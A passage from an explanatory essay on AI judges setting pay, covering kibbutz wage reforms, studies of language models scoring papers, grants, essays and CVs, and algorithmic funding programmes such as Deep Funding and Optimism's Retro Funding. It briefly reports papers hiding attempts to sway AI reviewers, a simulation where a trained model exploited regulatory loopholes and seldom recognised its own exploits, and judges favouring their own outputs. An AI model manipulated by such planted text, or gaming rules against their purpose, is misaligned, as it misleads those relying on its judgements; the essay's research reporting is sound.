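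The effect was concentrated where pay changed most. Students who spent all three years of high school under full market wages were 10 percentage points more likely to qualify for university, while the rate hardly changed for those under a partial reform. Later, students from the early group were 7 percentage points more likely to enrol at one of Israel's academic colleges, but no more likely to attend a university.

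Higher pay for education may not be the whole explanation. The reform also changed parents' incomes and weakened the feeling that members should study for the good of the community. Abramitzky and Lavy think these changes mattered less. Results improved most among children of less educated parents, whose incomes tended to fall, although the difference from other students was not statistically significant. A commentator on the economics blog Marginal Revolution accepted that incentives matter but doubted that the numbers would apply elsewhere. That doubt is fair because few countries would ever cut a tax rate from 100 per cent to 50 or less.

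Still, teenagers evidently noticed a change in what adults earned and prepared for it years in advance. They would probably respond to an AI judge too. If it rewarded elderly care generously, more students might train as carers. But people who spent four years training would depend on the judge still rating care as highly when they finished, and whoever ran the judge could change its instructions overnight.

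### Effects on attitudes and votes

The reforms also changed what members considered fair. *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior* (Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues, 2022) uses about 14,600 survey responses from 240 kibbutzim between 1993 and 2011. Members rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared answers before and after each kibbutz changed its pay.

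| Statement | Change in average support after the reform |
|---|---|
| Different wages for different work | +0.62 |
| Full privatisation | +0.41 |
| Extra pay for overtime | +0.26 |
| Mutual guarantee (the community looks after its weaker members) | +0.17 |

Support for overall equality fell slightly. Support for the principle "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" was already lukewarm and did not change. The estimates also showed no effect on support for common ownership of land and factories, although the paper's abstract reports a fall. Members thus became more willing to accept unequal wages, but also somewhat keener on protecting people who earned little. The views of older and less educated members shifted the same way, even though many of them stood to lose relative to their neighbours. They may have feared that their children would leave if nothing changed.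 Members also reported better living standards and a better work ethic after the reform.

It is hard to tell how much of this change the reform caused. A kibbutz could adopt it only with 75 per cent of the votes at a general meeting, so opinion must have shifted before wages did. In the surveys, attitudes began to change about two years earlier, when members were debating the plan. Abramitzky and colleagues count the debate as part of the reform, and they found a further shift after it took effect. When they allowed each kibbutz its own long-term trend, support for different wages still rose, but by less (0.37).

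Votes in national elections are less open to this objection. The researchers compared 61 kibbutzim that reformed in the year before an election with 59 that reformed in the year after one. Reforms took about two years to prepare and the elections were all called early, so whether a kibbutz reformed before or after an election was largely luck. Those that had already reformed gave fewer votes to left-wing parties and more to the centre and right. A separate comparison, using only the 1996 and 1999 elections, also found a shift from the left to the centre. The whole effect came from the less ideological kibbutzim. Israeli parties also disagree about religion and the conflict with the Palestinians, so people may vote for the right without favouring markets.

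Members had therefore argued about the new pay for years and approved it by a large majority. An official registrar also had to approve the new rules and check that they protected weaker members. People might be less willing to accept unequal incomes if a government introduced an AI judge without asking them.

### How far the comparison stretches

The economist David Autor told Stanford Magazine that the kibbutz is "almost like a laboratory for learning about incentives". In *The Experiment That Did Not Fail*, the anthropologist Alison Bowes (1990) warned that treating kibbutzim as an experiment may hide the particular problems they faced and their part in the development of Israel. *The Limits of the Commune* (Nye 2020), a review of Abramitzky's book on kibbutzim, attributes much of their early success to ideological commitment and the special circumstances of Israel's founding. For decades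 kibbutzim also received help from the government and Zionist organisations, so they did not always have to cover the costs of equality themselves.

Kibbutz members were an unusual group who made up less than 3 per cent of Israel's Jewish population. They or their parents had chosen the life, they knew one another, and they could move to Tel Aviv. A country has millions of people, most of whom are strangers to one another and never chose to join. Equal sharing would probably be harder to sustain across a country, because gossip cannot reach everyone. However, fewer skilled people would leave, because emigrating is harder than moving to the next town.

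The studies of schooling and voting also compare only kibbutzim that reformed early with others that reformed later, so they provide little evidence about kibbutzim that never reformed. Those kibbutzim had suffered less in the financial crisis and lost fewer members. According to Abramitzky and Lavy, many of them have since become even more successful, economically and socially. A community with enough wealth and conviction did not have to give up equal sharing.

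### When there is no outside wage

A kibbutz could look up a bookkeeper's market wage because millions of Israelis outside it were hiring and changing jobs. An AI judge that set incomes for a whole country would have no outside labour market to take wages from. It could start from the last market wages, but these would soon be out of date. A translator's wage in 2015, for example, depended on how many translators there were and how badly computers translated.

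The judge could instead raise the pay for any job that too few people applied for, as Twin Oaks once did with chores. That would show how much people disliked the work, but not whether it was worth doing. Cleaning sewers might pay about as much as digging holes at random, so somebody would first have to decide which jobs the country needed.

The closest way to copy the kibbutz method would be to leave part of the economy to the market and use its wages as a guide to pay in the rest. This might work well for bookkeepers if the market remained large. But if only one nurse in a hundred worked privately, and only for the rich, the private wage would mostly reflect what the rich were willing to pay.

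In the long-run economy that Amodei describes, even a large labour market might not help. If AI could do nearly every job cheaply, the outside wages for bookkeeping and laundry might both fall almost to zero. A kibbutz that still followed its formula would then return to equal sharing, because it would have to use its factories' profits to raise nearly all its members to the same minimum income.

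## Experiments on AI judges: accuracy, consistency and gaming

An AI judge with no outside wages to copy would have to value people's work from whatever evidence it had. No experiment has tested a model on that whole task, but researchers have had language models score papers, grant applications, essays and CVs, usually to see whether the scores match those of human experts. Many of these studies report a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two judges rank the work in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

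### Research papers and grant applications

*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human ratings of 7,083 papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Three to five human reviewers had rated each paper from 1 to 10. Scores from one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a rank correlation of 0.32 to 0.42 with the average human rating, depending on the model's instructions. With the simplest instructions, the model's scores differed from a typical reviewer's by 1.8 points, while two reviewers of the same paper differed by 1.4.

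DeepSeek was also too generous, by about 1.5 points on average. Telling it to be as selective as a senior committee member cut the excess to 0.2 points but hardly changed the rank correlation, which went from 0.38 to 0.39. The new instructions would therefore matter a great deal in a scheme that paid everyone above a certain score, but would make almost no difference in one that paid the top tenth.

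A much simpler program predicted the ratings better. Qin and colleagues trained a small text model on some of the papers and their human ratings, then used it to predict the ratings of the rest. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the actual ratings. It had learned what ICLR reviewers tend to like, which does not require the ability to check a proof.

Larger models may sometimes do something similar. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and Karlstrøm, 2026), three models scored 58 articles from one university department. Their scores correlated moderately with the department's own ratings, even when the models saw only the title and abstract. The paper therefore calls the scores a guess rather than an evaluation. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which many models' rankings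 of journal articles were somewhat similar to experts' rankings in some or all fields.

The largest test on grants is *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models on 2,267 British applications in engineering and the social sciences, using models that could run offline to keep the applications confidential. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose scores were averaged over ten attempts per application. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) ran a smaller test on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994.

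| Experts who scored the applications | AI's correlation with the experts | Experts' correlation with one another |
|---|---|---|
| British reviewers, individually | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| British panel members, individually | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Swedish experts, average score | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Because the British reviewers agreed so little with one another, the raw correlations make the model look almost as good as a reviewer. Suppose each reviewer's score combines an opinion that all reviewers share with a random error of their own. If two reviewers correlate 0.24 with each other, each correlates about 0.49 with the shared opinion, because 0.49 × 0.49 is 0.24. Even a perfect judge of the shared opinion would correlate only 0.49 with a single reviewer. Gemma's correlation of 0.19 with a single reviewer implies a correlation with the shared opinion of 0.19 ÷ 0.49, or a little under 0.4. A single reviewer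 is therefore a somewhat better guide to the shared opinion than ten attempts by the model.

Thelwall and colleagues also express this result as a choice between two applications. A funder using Gemma's scores would pick the one with the higher average human score between 57 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

The other two rows need some caution. The British panel members had seen the reviewers' scores before giving their own, which probably made them agree more. The Swedish figure of 0.62 compares whole panels, and only 26 applications went to two panels. The models were also at a disadvantage, since they saw only two sections of each British application. Larger and newer models may do better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on a set of hard comparisons. Agreement with the reference answers rose from 0.31 for OpenAI's GPT-4o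 to 0.61 for GPT-5.4, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

But even perfect agreement with experts would not show that the experts had measured contribution. Thelwall and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for the quality of a proposal. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed in 1997 that women among the Swedish applicants had needed to be considerably more productive than men to get comparable scores. A model that matched the Swedish experts exactly would have penalised the women too. A funder could instead wait and judge each project by its results, but a well-designed vaccine project may fail because of unpredictable side effects, and a rejected project may never take place.

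Researchers can test a model without relying on human scores by planting mistakes and checking whether the model finds them. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) did this with six British grant proposals in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. All the systems largely missed the passages the researchers had made unclear. The feedback was mostly valid but focused more on compliance with requirements than on the proposal as a whole. Having the model imitate a panel of experts cost more and worked no better than a single reading.

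### Essays, CVs and differences between groups

In 2024 Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of the American testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o score more than 13,000 school essays that human raters had already marked from 1 to 6. The model's marks were about 0.9 points lower than the human raters' on average, but about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students. Adding 0.9 to every mark would correct the general harshness, but Asian American students' marks would still average about 0.2 points below those the human raters gave them.

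Experiments on job applications usually change only the name on a CV. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington did this in 2024 with about 550 CVs and three models. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of tests, and names associated with women in only 11 per cent. A year later David Rozado asked 22 language models to choose between two equally qualified candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. They picked the woman about 57 per cent of the time. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the task, so a fair result from one model is weak evidence about another. Neither experiment compared the models' choices with how well people later did the job.

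Qin and colleagues found no clear link between the share of women among a paper's authors and the gap between its AI and human scores. Compared with the human reviewers, three of the four models scored papers from leading institutions slightly lower relative to other papers. The models may have undervalued those papers, or the reviewers may have overvalued them. Claude gave relatively low scores to papers with many industry authors, while GPT gave them relatively high ones.

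### Order, length and tone

Many AI judges compare two pieces of work instead of scoring each separately, and early ones often changed their verdict when the two swapped places. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) ran the same tests on two models from 2024 and five from 2026. Swapping the order changed 37 of every 100 verdicts by one older model and 21 by the other, beyond those that changed when the researchers asked again in the same order. For the newer models, the figure was at most 6.

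The bias towards longer answers has reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, rewarded padding, but all five newer models penalised it and often rejected the better answer when it was the padded one. In another study, *Judging the Judges* (2026), Claude gave lower marks to answers with added filler, GPT-4o hardly reacted, and three other models gave higher marks. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no effect of length in any of its 21 judges, but warns that this result comes from one set of questions and one way of measuring length.

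AI judges may also respond to the length of a paper's title. In the ICLR data, all four models were more generous, relative to the human reviewers, to the third of papers with the longest titles than to the third with the shortest. The difference was 0.7 to 0.9 points out of 10, even between papers that were otherwise similar. The title may not be the cause, since long titles may be more common in kinds of research that the models rate more highly. If it is the cause, an author could gain most of a point by adding a few words to the title.

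The 2026 models changed their verdicts about as readily as the 2024 ones when Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to an answer or rewrote it to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Marking down an answer with a fake citation may be good judgement, so a fair test would need real citations. The emotional versions may also have been less clear than the originals. The researchers did not test a confident tone, though they cite earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and AI judges.

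They also added a sentence giving an answer's writer an identity, such as "refugee" or "female". This changed no more verdicts than adding "software engineer". They warn that this result does not show the models are fair, because people normally reveal who they are through names, dialect or subject matter. The "writers" in these tests were AI assistants, so the results apply only indirectly to judgements of people.

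Using cheaper models could bring back some of the older biases. The same study tested eight models that return only a probability for each allowed answer, without writing any text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, which would appeal to a government that had to score millions of people every week. But all eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and several favoured whichever answer the majority supposedly preferred. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent. Asking twice, once in each order, removes the order bias for double the price, but there is no similarly simple remedy for the bias from tone.

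### What people change when an AI judges them

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 people, mostly in the setting of job and college applications. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, because they believed an AI would value this. To test this explanation, the researchers asked some participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to judge emotion and intuition. These participants then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human assessor.

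The shifts were modest on average but could change who got the job. If an employer had accepted only people who rated themselves above 6 out of 7 for analytical thinking, 27 per cent of participants in one study would have qualified with an AI assessor but not with a human one. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. The participants had no information about what the AI rewarded. If an AI judge set everyone's income, people would soon learn what it rewarded from their own and their neighbours' scores, and would probably adapt more.

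For *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), the researchers paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures and told each person that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge the results. A caption in the top 30 per cent for its picture earned its writer a dollar. ChatGPT and three graduate students later marked every caption out of 9, regardless of which judge had been assigned.

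| | Told a human would judge | Told ChatGPT would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average mark from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average mark from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Almog and colleagues conclude that people who expected an AI judge produced more but worse work, because both ChatGPT and the student markers rated their captions lower once the researchers adjusted for length. This conclusion depends on the adjustment. Without it, the students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. Writing more was part of people's response to the AI judge, and the students gave longer captions higher marks. An employer who shared the students' taste would have lost nothing by using ChatGPT and would have saved money, since it marked all the captions for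 $11.67 while the students cost $6,480.

The pasted text is more worrying when an AI judges contribution. People often paste text that another program wrote, and the graduate students gave captions with pasted text higher marks. It may not matter who wrote a caption if the aim is only to get a useful one, but to reward what a particular person added, the judge would have to work out how much of the caption was theirs.

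AI judges may also favour text written by AI. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text tended to give their own answers higher marks than other models' answers. In 2025, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang reported a similar bias in simulated hiring. Applicants who wrote their CV with the same model that the employer used for screening were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. If a judge with this bias set pay, someone who could not afford the right model, or did not know which one the judge was, would lose income without having contributed any less.

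Some people have tried to influence the judge directly. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found research papers from 14 institutions that contained attempts to sway AI reviewers. Their authors stood to gain a better review. Participants in the caption experiment could gain at most $20, and many of Goergen and colleagues' participants were only imagining an application. Few experiments have tied stakes as large as a livelihood to an AI's score, so they may well understate how hard people would try to influence it.

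### Finding gaps between a rule and its purpose

AI models may be able to find the weaknesses in a scoring system for people. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, health care and immigration. Thirty-two were based on real regulations in which people had found loopholes that the authorities later closed. The researchers gave a model the rules as they stood before those corrections, with a score to maximise. They did not ask it to look for loopholes.

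The model wrote plans, and a second model worked out what each plan would achieve and scored it. Training then made the first model more likely to produce plans like the successful ones. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, the program added a rule against it and continued. The trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real corrections had closed. For drug patents, it found them in roughly the order that American lawmakers and courts had dealt with them, then found some that Congress has discussed but not yet closed.

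The historical loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them. But it also found about 52 per cent of the loopholes that the researchers had planted in 40 invented systems. Even without special training, the model found 54 per cent of the historical loopholes and 61 per cent of those set in fictional worlds when the researchers sampled many plans from it. A patient ordinary user could therefore find many such loopholes.

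Closing the loopholes one at a time did not solve the problem because, in longer runs, later plans often complied with the wording of a new rule but still used the trick it was meant to stop. Soviet factories similarly found a way around each new success indicator. Making the penalties 20 times larger delayed the discoveries but hardly reduced them.

An AI judge could consider the purpose of a rule instead of applying a rigid formula, and refuse credit to a programmer who had split one fix into ten. But when Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to check its own plans, it identified only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative. A separate model might do better. All of this took place in a simulation, and the researchers also used a model to match plans to loopholes, although its results agreed with those of human checkers in 93 of 100 cases. The researchers suggest using the same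 method to test a regulation before it takes effect, and the designers of a contribution score could test it in the same way.

### The values behind a score

Even an AI judge that nobody could fool would have to decide how much different benefits are worth. In *Left Leaning Models* (2025), the economist Maxim Chupilkin asked GPT-4o mini to rate economic policies, such as a tax reform or a fiscal stimulus, from 0 to 100. He varied the forecast effects of each policy in every combination, which made 640 scenarios, and ran each one 100 times. On average, high unemployment lowered the rating by 16 points, greater inequality and environmental harm by about 14 each, a risk to financial stability by 13, high public debt by 9 and high inflation by 7. Higher growth raised it by only 3 points.

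Chupilkin describes this as leaning to the left, but the result depends partly on the size of the differences he put in the scenarios. The high and low growth forecasts differed by 1.5 percentage points, and a bigger difference would probably have had more effect. He also did not test people on the same scenarios. Still, the model clearly gave some factors more weight than others, although nobody had told it which to prioritise.

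Four other models rated the stimulus scenarios, and unemployment had the largest effect on each model's ratings. The effect ranged from 12 points for Claude Haiku to 42 for Claude Sonnet, both made by Anthropic. Newer models have since replaced all five and may weigh the factors differently.

Suppose an engineer automates a packing plant, which raises its output and eliminates 200 jobs. A judge that weighed unemployment as heavily as these models did might give her a low or even negative score, while one that put growth first might give her a very high one. Nobody has tested whether the models weigh these outcomes the same way when judging individuals as when judging policies. If they do, replacing one model with another from the same company could change her income considerably, even if both got the facts of her work right.

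### When everyone has the same judge

Different models make some of the same errors. In the Swedish study, the models' rankings correlated 0.34 with one another but only 0.22 with the experts'. All four models in the ICLR study were relatively harsh on papers on machine learning theory. Lukassen and colleagues found that the cheap models and the 2026 language models mostly changed their verdicts on the same questions.

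Suppose 10,000 good applicants each apply to five employers, and each employer's judge wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so about three people are rejected by every employer. If all five employers use one model that always gives an applicant the same verdict, they all reject the same 2,000 people.

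Human judges can also share biases, as the reviewers for the Swedish fellowships did against women. But their prejudices and blind spots usually differ enough to make a second application worthwhile. Using several companies' models would help somewhat less, because the models' errors overlap.

Correcting a shared model once would help all 2,000 people, but somebody would first have to notice the mistake. Employers often discover that they have overlooked someone good by seeing that person succeed at another firm, and in this case no other firm would have hired them.

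## Systems in use: algorithms that already pay for contribution

Some online communities already pay for contributions according to an algorithm's scores. Most of them build free software around Ethereum, a payment and computing network that no single company runs. The money goes to projects or volunteers, few of whom seem to depend on it for a living.

### Deep Funding

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed Deep Funding because he thought it was too hard to judge how much a piece of software had done for humanity. It might be easier to judge how much of the credit for a program belongs to each library it uses. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) describes the four steps of the original design.

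1. The organisers draw a graph that links each program to the software it depends on. The first graph had about 40,000 links.
2. Anyone can enter an AI model that proposes a weight for every link, meaning a share of the credit.
3. Human jurors compare a small random sample of pairs and decide which of the two deserves more credit.
4. The model that best predicts the jurors' answers sets the weights for the whole graph, and the money follows the weights.

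Buterin put up $250,000, of which $170,000 was for projects and the rest for people who built models.

A later round had $350,000 to divide among 98 projects and their dependencies. Go-ethereum, one of the main programs for running the network, had a weight of 3.1 per cent at the time, according to the organisers' account, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. At that weight, it would receive $10,850. If its "originality" were 80 per cent, it would keep $8,680 and pass on $2,170 to its dependencies.

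An AI model also helped decide who could take part. The model that won the trial round picked 80 of 201 new candidates, and the organisers then removed 27 that were inactive or were apps instead of infrastructure. They carried over 44 projects from the trial without checking them and added their own.

In this round, the weights come from prices in a prediction market. Traders buy tokens in projects they consider undervalued, and each token pays out according to the jurors' assessment. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta explain in *Deep Funding* that the original contest gave developers a reason to enter many models in the hope that one would win. A market also lets people limit their bets to software they know.

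The organisers argue that a project that tries to inflate its own weight will lose money to better-informed traders. Suppose go-ethereum's maintainers buy originality tokens until the price reaches a dollar, so that they can keep the whole $10,850. If the jurors later decide on 80 per cent, each token pays only 80 cents. But if the maintainers had to buy only 1,000 tokens, at an average of 90 cents, they would lose $100 on the tokens and gain $2,170 in funding. The defence works only if enough traders bet against them, and when the organisers published their account, people had traded only about $1,500. Yeung and colleagues would let jurors check suspicious prices and override them.

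### The juries

Between December 2024 and March 2025, jurors in the trial made 611 comparisons. One panel compared major Ethereum projects, which were fairly similar in importance. The other compared those projects' dependencies, which ranged from critical libraries to minor scripts.

| | Major projects | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors | 30 | 21 |
| Comparisons | 402 | 209 |
| Pairs that exactly two jurors judged | 60 | 28 |
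| Agreement on those pairs | 63% | 89% |

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The jurors agreed on 63 per cent of 60 pairs, or 38 pairs, and coin-tossers would do at least that well about once in 40 attempts. The jurors evidently shared some opinions about the major projects, but not strong ones. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal projects does little harm if the model gives them similar weights anyway. Jurors' estimates of how much better one project is than another can matter more.

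*Lessons from Building Verdict* describes this problem. Niemerg, who built the app that jurors used after the trial, counts about 45 jurors and 650 comparisons in the trial over roughly nine months. (The table's total of 51 adds the two panels, so it may count some people twice.) The median juror said the better project was five times as valuable, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other answers, this rating gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding, and the app had no way to show the juror that this would happen.

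Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences by a factor of about three. But jurors also disagreed 40 per cent of the time about which project should rank higher, and disagreement alone can shrink the ratio implied by their combined answers. Suppose six of ten jurors say A is five times as valuable as B, and four say B is five times as valuable as A. Four answers on each side cancel out, so the geometric mean of all ten is 5 to the power of 0.2, or about 1.4, even if no juror exaggerated. The method used for Deep Funding gives less weight to outlying answers, so it would shrink the ratio less.

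More jurors would help if the disagreements were mostly careless mistakes. But if some jurors care most about security and others about ease of use, a larger jury would only measure the split more accurately.

More jurors were also hard to find. After Verdict's public launch in December 2025, which Buterin publicised, about 20 people completed the whole process. Most of the data came from people an organiser had approached personally, and he collected nearly all the judgments on dependencies by sitting down with maintainers or calling them. Niemerg suggests requiring every project to supply a juror before it can receive money. These jurors would know their own software well but would also have an interest in the result.

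A committee of three decides which judgments count and accepts only those with strong reasons. Two of its members come from the Dev Tools Guild, which has its own projects in the competition. The organisers call the committee a stopgap and acknowledge that it "holds significant power".

### AI suggestions on the jurors' screens

Verdict shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project and an AI model's suggested answer, with a ratio and a short explanation. Jurors liked the summaries, and several attempted comparisons that they might otherwise have skipped. But the jurors' answers also settle the bets of people who use AI models to predict those answers, so AI now influences the answers used to judge AI predictions.

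The suggestions also depend on an existing ranking. In early attempts, simulated jurors tended to pick whichever project came first and to answer "five times" whatever the evidence. Niemerg therefore gave the model a set of weights made by another developer and instructed it to depart from them less than 10 per cent of the time. The summaries also used each project's existing rank to decide how important it should sound. A juror who knows little about a project therefore reads a description and then sees a suggestion, both based on the same ranking, and if the juror agrees, this looks like fresh support for that ranking.

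AI plays a larger part in weighting dependencies. A model searched each project's code to see how it used each library, then compared the libraries on criteria such as what would break without them and how hard they would be to replace. The first pass over about 13,000 links cost only $10 to $15, and no human panel could have read so much code for that price. Maintainers then saw a table with the AI's weights filled in and corrected those they disagreed with, perhaps four to seven out of 70. Several said that the AI had identified the three to five most important libraries in nearly every case. One argued that a library should get more weight because of planned work that the AI had no information about.

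If a maintainer corrects five weights out of 70, the other 65 mostly reflect the AI's opinion, whether the maintainer agreed with them or ran out of patience. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas, a contestant, treated the pre-filled weights as the best guide to the jury because most jurors probably edited only a few. Blending them with other public data reduced the error by only 12 per cent. The organisers could measure how much the suggestions sway jurors by hiding them from a random half of the jury, but Niemerg reports no such test.

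### A contest with published answers

The contest on dependencies covered 83 projects, but its public leaderboard scored only three of them. About a week before the end, the organisers published the jury's weights for those three. One contestant, Ash, had spent months on the problem and built a model with an error of 0.36. Ash then wrote prompts for the three projects based on the published answers. In one, Ash told Claude that three libraries deserved about 20 per cent each, and Claude gave them 20 per cent each. The error fell to 0.075, but this was no evidence of accuracy on the other 80 projects. Another contestant, James, who had led the leaderboard before the answers came out, complained that anyone could now get a perfect score.

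Ash said the older model was the most likely to work elsewhere, and the organisers can still rank the entries using jury data they have kept back. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin had taken a similar view of the trial, preferring to rely on the contest's own data and scoring formula rather than guess what jurors were thinking. That is sensible for someone who wants to win, but it produces a model of these jurors' answers, which may differ from what the software is worth.

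The contests also cast doubt on using the dependency graph to rank the major projects. Anas reports in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that a project's centrality in the graph had a slight negative correlation (−0.13) with the jury's weights. Jurors gave high weights to the programs that run Ethereum and to its technical specifications, on which little other software formally depends. By Ash's count, 39 of the 98 projects appeared in none of the comparisons released so far, so contestants had to guess what jurors would say about them.

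### Votes on projects, then votes on formulas

Optimism, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, rewarded past work instead. Its Retro Funding programme was based on the idea that people can agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. Cervone reports in *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* that even judging past work was hard. In the third round, voters felt overwhelmed by having to choose amounts for more than 600 projects, and borderline projects campaigned for the 17 votes they needed.

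In the fourth round, voters chose among metrics, such as the number of transactions, instead of projects. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that the top fifth of applicants received around 70 per cent of the money. The fifth round went back to projects, with each voter judging only 20 to 30, and produced very even awards. Teams could then gain by splitting up their work. Cervone estimates that a large project might receive 3 to 5 per cent of the money and a small one 1 to 2 per cent, because voters like to give everyone something. A large project that entered as five small ones could expect 5 to 10 per cent. (Splitting one contributor into two accounts paid off under the Shapley value too.)

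Cervone concludes that people are good at judging which of two things is more valuable and bad at judging by how much. The disagreements in Deep Funding's trial suggest that when projects are similar, people are not especially good at judging which is more valuable either.

In 2025 Optimism asked voters to choose a formula for setting monthly rewards. Cervone (2025) explains in *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round* that the formulas for apps combined three versions of each metric. "Adoption" was this month's figure, "growth" was the increase since last month, and "retention" was the lower of the two months' figures.

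| | Users last month | Users this month | Adoption | Growth | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 100 | 180 | 180 | 80 | 100 |
| App B | 200 | 190 | 190 | −10 | 190 |

Using the same accurate data, a formula that emphasised growth would favour A, and one that emphasised retention would favour B. Voters chose Goldilocks, a formula that emphasised retention.

Only one organisation, Open Source Observer, which Cervone co-founded, met the conditions for proposing formulas. In the discussion below Optimism's *Retro Funding Season 7 Governance Process*, a voter objected that whoever picked the method now had more influence than anyone else. Open Source Observer's data lead replied that it did not want to be the sole provider, and that building the first versions had been a huge amount of work.

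Voters chose the formulas for only one season. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* explains that voters found the choice too abstract, and that many picked the formula under which their favourite projects did best. Builders also disliked large changes in the formula. From then on, Open Source Observer maintained the formulas under the Optimism Foundation's oversight, and voters decided only on the programme's budget and scope, which still allowed them to stop the payments.

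### Keeping the weights secret

Optimism had planned to publish the data, metrics and results but keep the formulas' weights private until the end of the season, to prevent gaming. In the forum discussion *The Evolution of Retro Funding in 2025*, a member of Open Source Observer's team promised to publish the algorithms "with some lag". When Optimism announced the first of six monthly rewards, Cervone told readers that all the weights were already in a public repository.

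The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer showed in 2018 that secrecy about what counts can reduce gaming when a job has several tasks. If a teacher who dislikes risk knows that either test results or pupils' questions will count, but not which, she will divide her time between them instead of spending it all on test preparation. However, her pay also becomes less certain.

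But secret weights are hard to keep secret if the data and results are public. Suppose a score is *a* points per user plus *b* points per unit of fees. One project has 10 users and 4 units of fees and scores 32. Another has 5 users and 8 units of fees and scores 34. Then

10*a* + 4*b* = 32, and 5*a* + 8*b* = 34,

so *a* is 2 and *b* is 3. Optimism's formulas were more complicated, but the first month's results covered 187 apps, which would have given a determined team plenty of equations. A language model that judged each case in words would be harder to work out this way, though people could still learn a lot by comparing their scores.

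Secrecy also makes a score harder to challenge. Chinese villagers could dispute their work points because they knew how many each job should earn. A developer who doesn't know the weights can't tell whether a low score comes from a mistake or a harsh formula.

Yeung and colleagues, who designed Deep Funding, suggest instead not announcing in advance who the jurors are or which dependency weights they will check, much as students do not know which topics will come up in an exam. Traders then have a reason to get every weight right. The rules can stay public, so this seems a better form of secrecy, provided that the jurors cannot be identified from earlier rounds.

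### Did the money do any good?

Cervone's *Analyzing the impact of Retro Funding Season 7* evaluated the payments to apps. By July 2025 the programme had awarded 6.6 million OP, Optimism's currency, to 200 of 325 applicants. Between January and June, the value of customers' deposits in the funded apps rose by 21 per cent and transactions by 29 per cent. But deposits fell by $235 million if two large apps, Uniswap and Morpho, are excluded.

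Even a broader rise would not have shown that the rewards caused it. They paid for work that teams had already done, successful apps were more likely to apply, and many apps received other grants at the same time. Cervone acknowledges these problems and suggests paying a randomly chosen half of the borderline applicants in future and comparing them with the rest. In interviews, growing teams often said that the money had helped them hire people or keep going, while large, established teams said it had not changed their plans. The evaluation was not independent, because Cervone's organisation had built the formulas.

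The budget for apps fell from 8 million OP in Season 7 to at most 1.35 million in Season 8, according to the Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025). In January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that Retro Funding would stop for at least 12 months so that the organisation could concentrate on its core software. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) also announced an end to the organisation's experiments with community-led grants. A team that had hired a programmer because of its monthly rewards could not have kept those rewards by scoring better.

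### Scoring individuals

SourceCred, which began in 2018, scored people instead of projects. It adapted PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, to a graph of a community's code, reviews, forum posts and "likes". For example, of a bug fix's 12 points of credit, 8 might go to the programmer, 2 to the reviewer and 2 to the forum post that reported the bug, and from there to the post's author. The community chose the weights that determined this split. It could then divide a budget in proportion to people's scores. MakerDAO, the organisation behind a digital currency pegged to the dollar, used SourceCred to pay people for taking part in its forum.

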